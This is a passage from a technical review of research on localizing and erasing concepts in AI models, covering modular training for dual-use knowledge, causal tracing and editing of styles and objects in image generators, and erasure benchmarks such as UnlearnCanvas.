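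Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on a model with 800 million weights, using modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching a module off worked about as well as filtering its subject from the training data. It also resisted fine-tuning on 512 passages about as well as filtering, and much better than unlearning a finished model. GRAM also closely matched filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. Roland and colleagues deliberately let the shared weights learn from about half of the batches on sensitive subjects. They explain that this makes the model more competent when a module is on but separates the subjects less completely.

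GRAM has to be part of the original training, but *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to confine knowledge in an existing mixture-of-experts model. Such a model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Hazardous text can update only a few designated experts. General text trains the other experts while the designated ones are switched off, and the hazardous knowledge already in those other experts is supposed to fade. The attention layers stay frozen throughout, so any hazardous knowledge they hold would probably remain after a developer removed the designated experts.

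No developer appears to have announced a released model that confines knowledge to removable weights. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the GRAM results as preliminary. The company has not used the method in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

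## Image generators: where artistic styles and objects are represented

Zarei, Basu and colleagues acknowledge in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* that image generators have no equivalent of the language models with planted knowledge. Researchers therefore have to infer where a generator represents a concept by interfering with finished models. But image generators make it easier to compare objects with artistic styles, because the same model can draw a dog and imitate Van Gogh.

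### Tracing a style through Stable Diffusion

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted causal tracing to Stable Diffusion. They added random noise to the vectors for "Van Gogh" in a caption such as "A dog in the style of Van Gogh", which removed the style from the picture. Then, at every denoising step, they replaced one layer's activations with those from a normal run. If the style came back, they called that layer causal.

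Because a picture doesn't come with a probability, as a language model's answer does, the researchers used CLIP-Score, which measures how well a picture matches a caption according to CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. They chose the score that counts as a match by having people judge a small set of pictures. The captions for styles combined 80 everyday objects with seven artists or movements, and the captions for objects placed 24 objects in seven locations. They also traced colours and actions.

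The researchers found causal layers throughout the denoiser, with more in its later part. The first self-attention layer, which lets parts of the picture exchange information, was causal for style but not for objects, colours or actions. This would make sense if style is a property of the whole picture, but a single layer is weak evidence. The cross-attention layers, where the text enters the denoiser, were mostly not causal, which surprised them.

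The result was very different in the text encoder, which has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and an MLP. The only causal site was the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the words that name the concept. This was true of styles, objects, colours and actions, so each concept is localized to one site but shares that site with the others.

### Rewriting the text encoder

Basu, Zhao and colleagues used this site for an edit called Diff-QuickFix. It changes W, the matrix that produces the output of the first self-attention layer. To remove Van Gogh's style, the developer pairs "Van Gogh" with a neutral phrase such as "painting". The vector *k* is what W receives for "Van Gogh", and *v* is what W originally produced for "painting". The new matrix should turn *k* into *v* without moving far from the old matrix W₀, so the edit minimizes

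‖Wk − v‖² + λ‖W − W₀‖²

where λ sets how strongly to penalize changes. For a single pair, the solution is

W = W₀ + (v − W₀k)kᵀ / (λ + kᵀk)

If λ is small, "Van Gogh" now produces almost the same output as "painting". The output for another phrase, with input k′, moves by (v − W₀k) times kᵀk′/(λ + kᵀk). As with ROME, the damage to other concepts depends on how much their inputs overlap with the target's.

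The edit takes less than a second. It removed styles and objects about as well as methods that fine-tune the denoiser, as measured by CLIP-Score, and it could remove 50 artists' styles from one model. In example pictures, removing Van Gogh's style left Monet's intact.

The same edit failed in the other 11 self-attention layers of the text encoder. This is compatible with Hase and colleagues' finding, which was only that tracing doesn't help choose a different layer for each fact. In Stable Diffusion's text encoder, tracing identified the same layer for every concept, and that layer was a good one to edit.

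Later models don't have this convenient site. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found it in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, but not in SDXL, which combines two CLIP text encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses T5 instead. They concluded that the site appears only when a model uses one CLIP encoder and no other text encoder.

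Developers still design erasure methods around where concepts are represented. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) introduces HiRM, which changes only the first block of the text encoder but trains it to redirect the output of the last block. The reasoning is that early layers contain separate parts of objects and styles, and the full meaning emerges only at the end. In a later comparison, *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested HiRM on Stable Diffusion 3. The edit had almost no effect, as the share of pictures without the target concept was 31.4% before it and 35.2% after. This may be because Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders, and the others may still pass on the concept.

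An edit to the text encoder also leaves the denoiser unchanged. Developers can plug HiRM's edited encoder into other generators, including Flux, but anyone who has the weights can just as easily plug the original encoder back in.

### Swapping the prompt in a few layers

Since tracing no longer gave a clear location, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues tried another experiment, LocoGen. A generator normally sends the same encoded prompt to all its cross-attention layers. LocoGen sends most of them "A house in the style of Van Gogh" but gives a few adjacent layers a neutral prompt that specifies only a painting. If the picture loses Van Gogh's style, those layers control the style.

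The researchers tried every run of adjacent layers of a given length and looked for the shortest length that worked. They considered only adjacent layers because there are so many other combinations. SDXL has 70 cross-attention layers, which gives 66 runs of five adjacent layers but about 12 million ways to choose any five.

The table shows the layers they identified. A "fact" here means who holds an office, such as British monarch, so the picture shows a particular person. OpenJourney is Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on pictures from another generator, Midjourney.

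| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Layers 8–9 | Layers 6–7 | Layers 6–7 |
| OpenJourney | Layers 8–9 | Layers 6–7 | Layers 6–7 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | From layer 8 | From layer 8 | From layer 7 |
| SDXL | Three layers from 45 | Five layers from 15 | From layer 45 |
| DeepFloyd | Depends on the artist | Depends on the prompt | Depends on the office |

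Style occupied fewer layers than objects in SDXL. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, they occupied the same number of layers but at different positions. Facts shared their layers with objects in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and began at the same layer as style in SDXL, so the grouping of concepts also differed between the models. OpenJourney's layers matched those of Stable Diffusion 1.5 despite its additional training, which suggests that a model's architecture affects the location more than its fine-tuning data does.

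These results rest on few examples. To check them, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues asked five people to rate how much each swap had changed a picture, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The test covered three painters (Van Gogh, Monet and Dalí), three objects (a cat, Snoopy and Nemo) and two offices, in every model except DeepFloyd. A rating of at least 4 was less common for styles than for objects:

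| Rating | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 | 90.3% | 92.2% | 100% |
| At least 4 | 37.5% | 62.2% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 13.9% | 39.4% | 59.2% |

So most of the style swaps weakened the style without removing it. Some of the style probably entered through other layers, which would make it less localized than the layer counts indicate. But it may also be easier to see that a cat has become a dog than that a painting has completely lost Monet's style.

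### Why restoring and swapping give different maps

Tracing experiments found causal layers across most of Stable Diffusion's denoiser, while LocoGen found that two layers could control a concept. Both findings can be right because the experiments measure different things.

Suppose the words "Van Gogh" affect the picture only at cross-attention layers 8 and 9, and every later layer works on a picture that already has his brushstrokes. Giving layers 8 and 9 a neutral prompt would remove the style, and changing the prompt anywhere else would do nothing. LocoGen would therefore identify two layers, but tracing could identify many more. When researchers copy a later layer's activations from the normal run at every denoising step, they also copy the brushstrokes, so the style may come back even though that layer never received the words.

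Tracing can also miss the layers that LocoGen finds if the style depends on layers 8 and 9 together, just as it can miss two MLPs that a language model depends on together. This may be why tracing found so little in the cross-attention layers.

LocoGen can also overstate how many layers a style depends on, because each swap covers a run of adjacent layers. If layers 3 and 12 can each supply the style without the other, a swap removes it only when the run includes both. The style then appears to occupy ten layers when it depends on two.

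LocoGen identifies layers where a developer can stop a prompt from producing a concept, but not the weights that generate visual features such as brushstrokes. Changing the layers it identifies is likely to produce what Lu and colleagues call guidance-based avoidance, in which the model could still generate the concept in another way.

### Editing layers and silencing neurons

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues then used their method, LocoEdit, to edit the layers they had found. It applies a formula like Diff-QuickFix's to the key and value matrices of those layers, so that they process "Van Gogh" as they would "painting". LocoEdit worked on both versions of Stable Diffusion, OpenJourney and SDXL. In example pictures of objects and facts, it also worked better than editing every cross-attention layer.

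Style edits lowered the style's CLIP-Score less in SDXL than in Stable Diffusion 1.5, even though style was more concentrated in SDXL, where it took up three of 70 layers rather than two of 16. This doesn't support the idea that concentration makes a concept easier to edit, although another difference between the models could explain the result.

The researchers also measured the damage to ordinary pictures, using 320 prompts that put everyday objects in simple settings. The average CLIP-Score fell from 30.04 to 29.99 after style edits and to 29.40 after object edits. Diff-QuickFix also did more damage when it removed objects than when it removed styles. We would expect this if objects overlap more with other things people ask for. But all 320 prompts named objects and none named a painter, so the test was more likely to detect damage from removing an object.

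To remove styles, the researchers targeted individual neurons instead of whole layers. They ranked the 1,280 neurons in the keys and values of the controlling layers by how much their activations differed between prompts with and without an artist's name. Silencing the top 50 or 100 while Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated images was enough to remove styles such as Van Gogh's. Silencing more removed more of the style but made the images worse, probably because the same neurons also help represent other things.

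This problem is expected from superposition, and it limits how precisely neurons can be edited. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about removing concepts from diffusion models by targeting neurons, and uses a sparse autoencoder to target individual features instead. In the neuron experiment, the researchers silenced neurons only for styles, so the results don't show that styles are more concentrated than objects. They also ranked the neurons with largely the same prompts they used for testing, so the results may be worse on new prompts.

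DeepFloyd was the exception throughout. Its controlling layers depended on the prompt. They started at layer 12 for Van Gogh's style, layer 16 for Monet's, layer 6 for the British monarch and layer 12 for the US president. Even when LocoEdit targeted the right layers, the edited model produced meaningless pictures.

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues attribute this failure to the text encoder. In CLIP's encoder, each token receives information only from earlier tokens, so the last token of "Van Gogh" summarizes the name, and LocoEdit remaps that token. In DeepFloyd's T5 encoder, information flows in both directions, so other tokens in the prompt also carry information about Van Gogh. Remapping one token is not enough, and remapping all of them could destroy too much. The layers that held DeepFloyd's concepts could be identified, but a map of those layers couldn't show that the concepts were spread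 across tokens.

### Characters, animals and painters in newer models

Zarei and colleagues studied three generators that use transformers instead of U-Nets: PixArt-α, with 28 blocks, Flux, with 57, and SANA, with 10. They measured how much the words for a concept contribute to the image in each block. They multiplied the attention weights from the image to those words by the words' value vectors, then took the length of the result. They ranked the blocks by this measure and gave the top few a neutral prompt, such as "a character" instead of "the Batman", to see whether the concept disappeared.

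Their collection of concepts is far larger than the one used for LocoGen. It has 1,108 artists, 40 animals, 31 copyrighted characters, 30 celebrities, 20 places and 50 kinds of sensitive content.

In Flux, characters, places and celebrities disappeared much more easily than animals did. Replacing the prompt in two of the 57 blocks noticeably weakened copyrighted characters. The other two models didn't show this pattern. SANA concentrated most concepts in a narrow set of blocks, while PixArt-α spread them more widely.

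The difference in Flux may be between individuals and broad categories. It can't be between styles and objects, because all of these categories are object-like. Batman and the Eiffel Tower are each one thing, but a panther shares its fur, legs and posture with many other animals. If this explanation is right, the concentrated concepts would also be the ones with less overlap. Alternatively, when some blocks receive "an animal" and the rest still receive "a panther", a little information about the panther may be enough to turn the animal into one, even if the model represents panthers in only a few blocks.

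Styles differed just as much from one another in how many blocks it took to remove them. In PixArt-α, replacing the prompt in four blocks removed the styles of about 80% of the artists. Picasso's style took six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's took about 12, or more than 40% of the model's blocks. Van Gogh's style is a standard test case for erasure, but results for it may not be typical of other artists' styles.

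Zarei and colleagues suspected that detailed styles occupy more blocks than simple ones. The styles of Patrick Caulfield, who painted flat areas of colour, and James Turrell, who works with light, disappeared after changes to very few blocks, while Monet's needed many. To test the idea, they grouped artists by how many blocks had to be changed and asked GPT-4o, a language model, whether the groups matched any characteristics of the artists' work. It described the groups with few blocks as more abstract and simple, and those with many as more detailed and textured. This result is only suggestive, because GPT-4o was told how the artists were grouped and could have produced an explanation for almost any grouping. A better test would have people rate the works without knowing the number of blocks.

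The ranking is a good but imperfect guide. When the researchers tried every set of six adjacent blocks in PixArt-α, the best set lowered a measure of style similarity from 0.848 to 0.767, while the six highest-ranked blocks lowered it to 0.778. Trying every set took about 28 times as long as using the ranking.

### Unlearning in selected blocks

Zarei and colleagues then tested whether the ranking helps with unlearning. They chose the 30 artists that PixArt-α imitated best and trained the model to respond to each artist's name as it would to "a painting". In one version they changed only the five highest-ranked blocks, and in the other they changed all 28.

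After 200 training steps, both versions had removed the styles about equally well. The version with five blocks did less damage to other styles and to overall image quality. Training it was 15–20% faster and used about 30% less memory.

These are useful savings, but the comparison doesn't show that the ranking found the right blocks, because changing any five blocks might do less damage than changing all 28. When Lee and colleagues compared the true location with a random set of weights in language models, the random set did as well. Zarei and colleagues also didn't test whether the styles returned under attack or after further training.

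Li, Liu and colleagues did include a random comparison, in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their method, CeFlune, selects certain linear modules, each a whole weight matrix, and trains only those. It compares each module's activity during generation when the prompt names the concept with its activity when the prompt is empty, and selects the modules where the two patterns are not significantly correlated. For the concept "parachute", it selected six modules, about 2% of the total.

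| Modules trained | Pictures without the concept | Concept recovered by an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by CeFlune | 96.8% | 43.5% |
| Random, same number of modules | 67.1% | 88.6% |
| Random, similar number of weights | 74.5% | 85.4% |

The figures are averages over six concepts, including nudity, Van Gogh's style and several objects. The attack searches for a starting noise pattern that makes the edited model generate the concept again.

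Here the location clearly mattered, unlike in the experiment by Lee and colleagues. This may be partly because they compared units of the same type, while the random modules in Stable Diffusion could be any weight matrices, including some with little influence on the picture. The attack results are harder to interpret than the erasure results, because the versions that used random modules had removed less of the concept before the attack.

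Even a well-chosen location didn't make the removal resistant to retraining. After CeFlune had removed Van Gogh's style, the researchers trained small additional matrices on 2,000 pictures in that style, and after 100 steps the style appeared in every test picture. But this training may simply have taught the model the style again.

CeFlune's locations are not very specific to one concept, either. When Li, Liu and colleagues mapped 40 concepts, some pairs from different categories had an overlap score of 0.71. The score is the number of modules two concepts share, divided by the number used by at least one of them, so two sets of six modules that share five would score 5/7, or 0.71. Some of this overlap may come from using an empty prompt for comparison, because a module that responds to any prompt could then be selected for both parachutes and churches. Comparing "a parachute" with a related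 but neutral prompt, as LocoGen and Zarei and colleagues did, would remove more such modules.

### When a layer is too large a unit

Some newer generators, called visual autoregressive models, draw a low-resolution version of the picture and then add detail at increasingly fine scales, instead of denoising. In *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts in three of these models by layer, scale and position in the picture. They measured a word's contribution in a similar way to Zarei and colleagues.

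To see which of these mattered, they trained Infinity, one of the three models, to stop producing nudity, and restricted the changes to the model in different ways. The table shows how many cases of nudity a detector found in pictures generated from 4,703 prompts. FID measures how much the model's ordinary pictures differ from real ones, so lower is better.

| Where training changed the model | Nudity detections | FID |
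|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (original model) | 211 | 29.3 |
| Everywhere | 82 | 30.1 |
| Selected layers | 96 | 33.2 |
| Selected scales | 159 | 48.2 |
| Selected layers and scales | 87 | 31.9 |
| Selected layers, scales and positions | 75 | 29.9 |

Training only selected layers did worse on both measures than training everywhere. Only the full combination did better than training everywhere, and only modestly. Nearly 95% of what the method targeted lay in the first two of ten scales, before the picture had any fine detail. In these models, when a concept appears during generation seems to matter as well as which layer it is in. Researchers who looked only at layers could conclude that a concept was diffuse when it was concentrated in the first few scales.

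### Whether styles are more localized than objects

Styles are more localized than objects in some models, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule. The strongest evidence for such a rule comes from SDXL, where style took up three layers and objects took up five. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, both took up the same number of layers, and human raters found that swapping the prompt removed styles less completely than it replaced objects.

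Zarei and colleagues' results for painters and animals in newer models can't be compared directly, because they used a different score for styles than for other categories. The usual scores are unreliable for styles. Concentration also varied widely within each kind of concept. Some painters' styles took up four blocks of PixArt-α and others about 12, while in Flux, characters were concentrated but animals weren't. A developer therefore learns little about how concentrated a concept is from knowing that it is a style.

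Styles and objects are often represented in different parts of a model. *SplitFlux* (2025) uses such a difference between the blocks of Flux to separate a picture's content from its style. But the locations can differ without one being smaller than the other, as in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Models that interpret pictures rather than generate them also provide evidence against a general rule. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested where steering was most effective in two sizes of Gemma 3, an open model that accepts both text and pictures. The best layers for particular things formed two clusters, while those for visual styles were widely scattered. Because this scatter is between examples, each style could still be concentrated in its own layer. If so, a developer would need to locate each style separately, as with the painters in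 DeepFloyd.

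## Benchmarks that erase both styles and objects

Maps of where a model represents styles and objects haven't settled which are easier to remove. A more direct test is to erase many of each from the same model with the same methods and compare the results. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) built such a test in *UNLEARNCANVAS*, now a standard benchmark for erasure in image generators.

### How UnlearnCanvas works

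Zhang and colleagues collected 20 photographs for each of 20 kinds of object, such as dogs, towers and waterfalls. They used Fotor, an online photo service, to redraw every photograph in 60 styles, producing 24,000 pictures. Some styles imitate a painter or movement, such as Van Gogh or Cubism, while others are effects such as Neon Lines and Warm Love. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the pictures, using captions such as "An image of dogs in Van Gogh style". They also trained classifiers to identify the style and the object in a picture.

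They then erased 50 of the styles and all 20 objects, one at a time, and calculated three scores. If the target is Van Gogh's style, for example, the erasure score is the percentage of pictures prompted with his name in which the classifier doesn't detect his style. Same-kind retention is the classifier's accuracy on the other styles, and cross-kind retention is its accuracy on objects.

The table gives the results for nine methods, in percent.

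| Method | What it changes | Styles: erased | Same kind kept | Other kind kept | Objects: erased | Same kind kept | Other kind kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Cross-attention weights | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| FMN | Cross-attention weights | 88.5 | 56.8 | 46.6 | 45.6 | 90.6 | 73.5 |
| UCE | Cross-attention weights, by formula | 98.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 |
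| CA | Weights, by fine-tuning | 60.8 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 46.7 | 90.1 | 82.0 |
| SalUn | Weights chosen by their gradients | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
| SEOT | Vectors for the prompt's words | 56.9 | 94.7 | 84.3 | 23.3 | 95.6 | 82.7 |
| SPM | Small added modules | 60.9 | 92.4 | 84.3 | 71.3 | 90.8 | 81.7 |
| EDiff | Cross-attention weights | 92.4 | 73.9 | 98.9 | 86.7 | 94.0 | 48.5 |
| SHS | Selected weights, reset and retrained | 95.8 | 80.4 | 43.3 | 80.7 | 81.2 | 68.0 |

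### Which methods erase styles more easily

Seven of the nine methods scored higher on erasing styles than on erasing objects. The average was 82.1% for styles and 69.7% for objects, but FMN and SEOT account for more than two thirds of that difference. SalUn erased styles and objects about equally well, and SPM scored ten points higher on objects.

FMN has the largest gap between erasing styles (88.48%) and erasing objects (45.64%), but its same-kind retention was also much lower after style erasures (56.8%) than after object erasures (90.6%). A stronger edit might have removed more of the objects, so the gap may partly reflect how strongly FMN changed the model in each case. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem in language models by comparing retention at equal levels of forgetting, which UnlearnCanvas doesn't do.

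SEOT gives cleaner evidence because it erased styles more than twice as often as objects, with nearly the same retention for both. ESD, UCE and CA also did better with styles on all three scores, but SalUn did better with objects on all three. Even on this benchmark, then, a developer can't assume that styles are easier to erase.

Retention doesn't follow the same pattern as erasure. Average same-kind retention was 80.6% after style erasures and 81.5% after object erasures. Cross-kind retention was higher after style erasures (76.3% versus 68.3%), but only because ESD and EDiff lost about half of the styles when they erased objects. Without those two methods, the difference reverses.

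ESD's object results also depend on two choices in the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues found that after ESD erased an object, the model's pictures often had no clear subject and looked like waves or foliage. The classifier has to pick one of 20 objects, so it labeled these pictures "Sea" or "Trees", and ESD seemed to fail when the target was the sea. The benchmark also trained only the cross-attention weights when it applied ESD. According to *Concept Acupuncturist*, ESD's own procedure trains only those weights for styles but a different set for objects.

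### Erasing learned features

Three newer methods edit the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of the generator's weights. SAeUron (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) trains the autoencoder on the output of one cross-attention block. It scores each feature by its share of the total activation on pictures with the concept, minus its share on pictures without the concept. SAeUron multiplies the highest-scoring features by a negative number while the generator runs, so it is closer to steering than to unlearning.

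An ordinary sparse autoencoder is not trained to give each concept its own features. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains it further with concept labels, to make one chosen feature respond whenever its concept is present. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) allows several features per concept. Its method, SAEParate, trains the autoencoder to produce similar activations for pictures of the same concept and different activations for pictures of different concepts.

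| Method | Styles: erased | Same kind kept | Other kind kept | Objects: erased | Same kind kept | Other kind kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, published results | 95.8 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 78.8 | 95.5 | 95.6 |
| SAeUron, rerun by Cassano and colleagues | – | – | – | 87.2 | 85.6 | 74.1 |
| SAEmnesia | 96.6 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 |
| SAEParate | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 95.2 | 95.9 | 94.3 |

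SAeUron's two sets of object results differ because the rerun erased more and retained less than the published run. In the published results, SAeUron's gap between styles and objects is 17 points, larger than the average gap for the nine older methods. Intervening on learned features instead of weights therefore doesn't narrow the gap by itself.

The gap narrowed to 4.4 points for SAEParate and 2.0 for SAEmnesia, which both train the features to separate concepts. SAEmnesia's object score varied by 2.6 points between random seeds, so its gap could be noise. All three methods use the same generator and leave it unchanged, so most of SAeUron's gap must come from its dictionary of features, not from a limit in how the generator represents objects.

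Overlap between features is a likely reason. In an ordinary autoencoder, Kim and colleagues often selected some of the same features for different objects. SAEParate's training eliminated this overlap and, in a smaller experiment, raised object erasure from 58.1% to 95.6% with little change in retention. These results show that separating concepts in the dictionary helps, but they don't measure how much the concepts overlap in the generator.

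Kim and colleagues suppressed one feature for each style. For objects, they tuned the number, which ranged from one for fish to four for humans and averaged 2.4. This is some evidence that styles are concentrated in fewer learned features than objects are. But styles and objects had separate autoencoders, attached to different blocks, and a different block or training setting might change the counts.

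The high style scores in the table apply only to styles the autoencoder had already learned. When Cassano and colleagues trained SAEmnesia with labels for half of the styles and erased the other half, the erasure score was 53.1%, compared with 96.6% in the main experiment. SAeUron did slightly worse, at 50.7%.

### Van Gogh, churches and parachutes

*Concept Acupuncturist* compares its own method, which uses learned features, with ConceptPrune, which switches off neurons, in generators not fine-tuned on UnlearnCanvas. Its method suppresses selected features of a sparse autoencoder, records what the cross-attention block would then output, and trains the block to produce that output without the autoencoder. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which a classifier no longer found Van Gogh's style, and the average of the same measure for churches and parachutes.

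| Generator | Neurons: Van Gogh | Neurons: objects | Features: Van Gogh | Features: objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo, one step | 75.6 | 20.6 | 95.9 | 65.0 |
| SDXL-Turbo, four steps | 66.1 | 21.4 | 62.5 | 58.2 |
| SDXL | 93.6 | 59.0 | 93.6 | 82.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 81.6 | 27.0 | 91.6 | 97.0 |

In every generator, the gap was smaller with features, and in Stable Diffusion 1.4 it reversed. However, the comparison covers only one style and two objects. The researchers also tuned their own method separately for each concept but ran ConceptPrune from its official code, so some of the improvement may come from tuning.

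Churches and parachutes involved more features, spread more widely, than Van Gogh's style or nudity did. Suppressing a single feature removed nudity, but suppressing any one of the five most active features for churches did not remove churches. Parachutes were the hardest to erase from SDXL-Turbo. In SDXL, the same method removed parachutes from every picture but churches from only 64%, so neither object was consistently harder to erase.

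### Erasing one concept after another

A developer who receives removal requests over time has to erase each new concept without bringing back earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this by erasing six styles in a row. ESD at first removed the earliest style from every picture, but its removal score for that style fell to 75% after five more erasures. None of the later training was meant to restore the style, so its return suggests that the erasure may not be durable. UCE's average retention fell from 81.4% to 29.4% at the second erasure.

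Methods based on sparse autoencoders avoid some of this because each erasure adds its own multiplier and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. In the same six-style test, SAeUron's erasure score stayed near 97%, and SAEmnesia's rose from 96.8% to 99.0%.

Objects were harder to erase than styles. After erasing nine objects, Cassano and colleagues measured erasure scores of 92.4% for SAEmnesia and 64% for SAeUron, while average retention had fallen to 60.9% and 48.4%, respectively. Part of the difference from styles may be due to the larger share of concepts erased, which was nine of the benchmark's 20 objects (45%) compared with six of its 50 styles (12%).

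*Concept Acupuncturist* gives a more specific reason why one erasure might interfere with another: the two concepts may share a location in the model. Its method located nudity and Van Gogh's style in different blocks, and combining the two edited blocks preserved both erasures. It located churches and parachutes in the same block, and when both were erased, the score for churches fell from 80% to 64%. These results fit the explanation, but the paper tested only one pair of each type.

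### Subtypes and combinations

Every UnlearnCanvas prompt for an erased object uses the same name for it. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts* (2025) found that users can get around an erasure by asking for a subtype of the object or for a combination that includes it. A model that no longer draws a "vehicle" might still draw a car or a red car. Kim and colleagues removed golden retrievers selectively, which suggests that a subtype can have its own features. If so, suppressing the features for "dog" may leave some breeds intact.

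Styles can also be prompted indirectly. UnlearnCanvas treats Monet, Impressionism, Picasso and Cubism as separate styles, although Monet is a subtype of Impressionism and Picasso is, in part, a subtype of Cubism. If a method erases Impressionism and the model can still imitate Monet, the benchmark counts this as successful retention, although someone who wanted Impressionism gone might consider the erasure incomplete. A prompt could also describe thick, swirling brushstrokes or name *The Starry Night* without mentioning Van Gogh. There are probably more ways to prompt for objects indirectly, since a prompt for a horse could ask for a pony, a foal or a cavalry charge, but UnlearnCanvas doesn't test indirect prompts for either styles or objects.

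Combinations also allow styles and objects to be compared within a single edit. Zhang and colleagues tested whether each of the nine older methods could erase 50 pairs, such as dogs in Van Gogh's style, while preserving dogs in other styles and other objects in Van Gogh's style. ESD erased the pairs in 91.4% of cases, but afterwards it produced the style correctly with other objects only 4.9% of the time, and the object correctly in other styles 14.7% of the time. Six of the nine methods damaged the style more than the object. Both losses come from the same edit, so a difference in edit strength can't explain this result. It is therefore useful evidence that styles are somewhat easier to remove than objects.

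Erasing a style-object pair doesn't have to damage the style or the object. SAEParate, using an autoencoder trained on the pairs, erased them in 94.1% of cases and kept both the style and the object more than 91% of the time. Kim and colleagues adapted SAEmnesia by giving each pair one feature, and this version kept the object only 11.2% of the time.

### Other explanations for the gap

Style could appear easier to erase because it is harder to judge. If a classifier often fails to recognize Van Gogh's style in an ordinary picture, its misses will be counted as successful erasures. This is a serious problem with real painters. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on WikiArt, a collection of real paintings, a classifier recognized the intended style in only 41.2% of the model's pictures. In the tests on SDXL-Turbo, the classifier missed Van Gogh's style in 57.7% of one-step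 pictures from the unedited model, compared with 1.6% for churches, which inflates the one-step Van Gogh results in the previous table. With four steps, it missed his style in only 7.7%.

In UnlearnCanvas, poor recognition can't explain the gap, because the classifier identified the style correctly in 98.8% of pictures from the fine-tuned model. But the classifier may still be too sensitive. A slight change to a picture could shift its label from "Sketch" to "Pencil Drawing", which counts as a complete erasure, while a dog usually has to change a lot before it stops looking like a dog. Human raters in the study by Basu, Rezaei and colleagues more often saw a complete change in objects than in styles, the opposite of what the benchmark reports.

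Fine-tuning is another possible cause. Stable Diffusion had learned about dogs from many varied pictures, but it probably learned the Fotor version of Warm Love only from the benchmark, and newly learned styles might be easier to remove. Tests on unmodified generators suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, ESD scored 98% on Van Gogh and about 59% on the two objects, although UCE showed little difference, scoring 60% and 62%.

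The fixed wording around style names may also matter. In UnlearnCanvas, a style's name always comes just before the word "style" in both the fine-tuning captions and the test prompts. An edit could break the link between that phrase and the style without removing the style itself. Objects also appear in a fixed position, but the model had already been trained on them in many other phrases before fine-tuning.

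Synonyms can't directly explain why erased objects still appear in UnlearnCanvas, because its test prompts contain none. They could matter indirectly if the model learned each object from many names and so stored it more redundantly. Kim and colleagues tested SAEParate on pairs of styles and objects, using prompts with reworded templates, synonyms for objects and descriptions of styles. Erasure fell from 86.2% to 81.3%, while retention barely changed. They reported only a combined result, so it isn't clear whether the synonyms for objects caused more of the drop than the descriptions of styles.

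### Kind is not a measurement of representation

UnlearnCanvas can show that a method works better on one kind of concept than the other in a particular model, but it can't show why, because it doesn't measure the representation before the edit. The differences between methods already count against a simple explanation, since SalUn and SPM worked on the same fine-tuned model as FMN and SEOT but didn't erase styles more easily than objects.

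The division into styles and objects is also crude. Cassano and colleagues report that SAEmnesia has difficulty erasing objects that blend into the style of a picture, such as flames and jellyfish. Kim and colleagues needed the strongest suppression for these same objects. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if resembling a style made a concept easier to erase.

Measurements taken after an erasure have their own problems. *Concept Acupuncturist* compares the 20 most active features before and after an edit, and combines the results into a score:

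score = [(1 − r_target) + r_other] / 2

Here r_target is the fraction of those features that stay the same for prompts with the target concept, and r_other is the fraction for other prompts. A perfect edit scores 1. An edit that changes nothing scores 0.5 because both fractions are 1, but an edit that replaces every feature also scores 0.5 because both fractions are 0. UCE averaged 0.57. The researchers interpret this as a weak edit that did little harm, but the score would also fit an edit that changed almost every feature.

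The score doesn't closely match the visible result, either. The researchers' own method scored 0.85 for parachutes and 0.83 for Van Gogh's style in SDXL-Turbo, although it removed parachutes from fewer than half of the pictures.

A better test of the four candidate predictors would measure them for each concept in the original model and compare the results with that concept's erasure score. UnlearnCanvas suits this test because it reports results for individual concepts, so researchers could check whether concentration or overlap predicts erasure scores among styles alone and among objects alone.

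## Measurements that forecast how well erasure will work

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, tested whether a concept's overlap with others predicts the damage done by erasing it. They measured the overlap for several concepts in an unmodified image generator, erased the concepts one at a time with up to thirteen methods, and compared the measurements with the damage. They also present a proof that more overlap forces more damage, but their experiments are better evidence for this than the proof is.

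### Concepts as regions

Wang and colleagues treat a concept as a region of activation space, rather than as the line used in the proofs about directions. They take activations from one cross-attention layer in the middle of Stable Diffusion 1.4, halfway through denoising, and average them over the picture, which gives one point per prompt. The points for all prompts that produce a horse make up the horse region. They then extend each region to include everything within a distance ρ of it.

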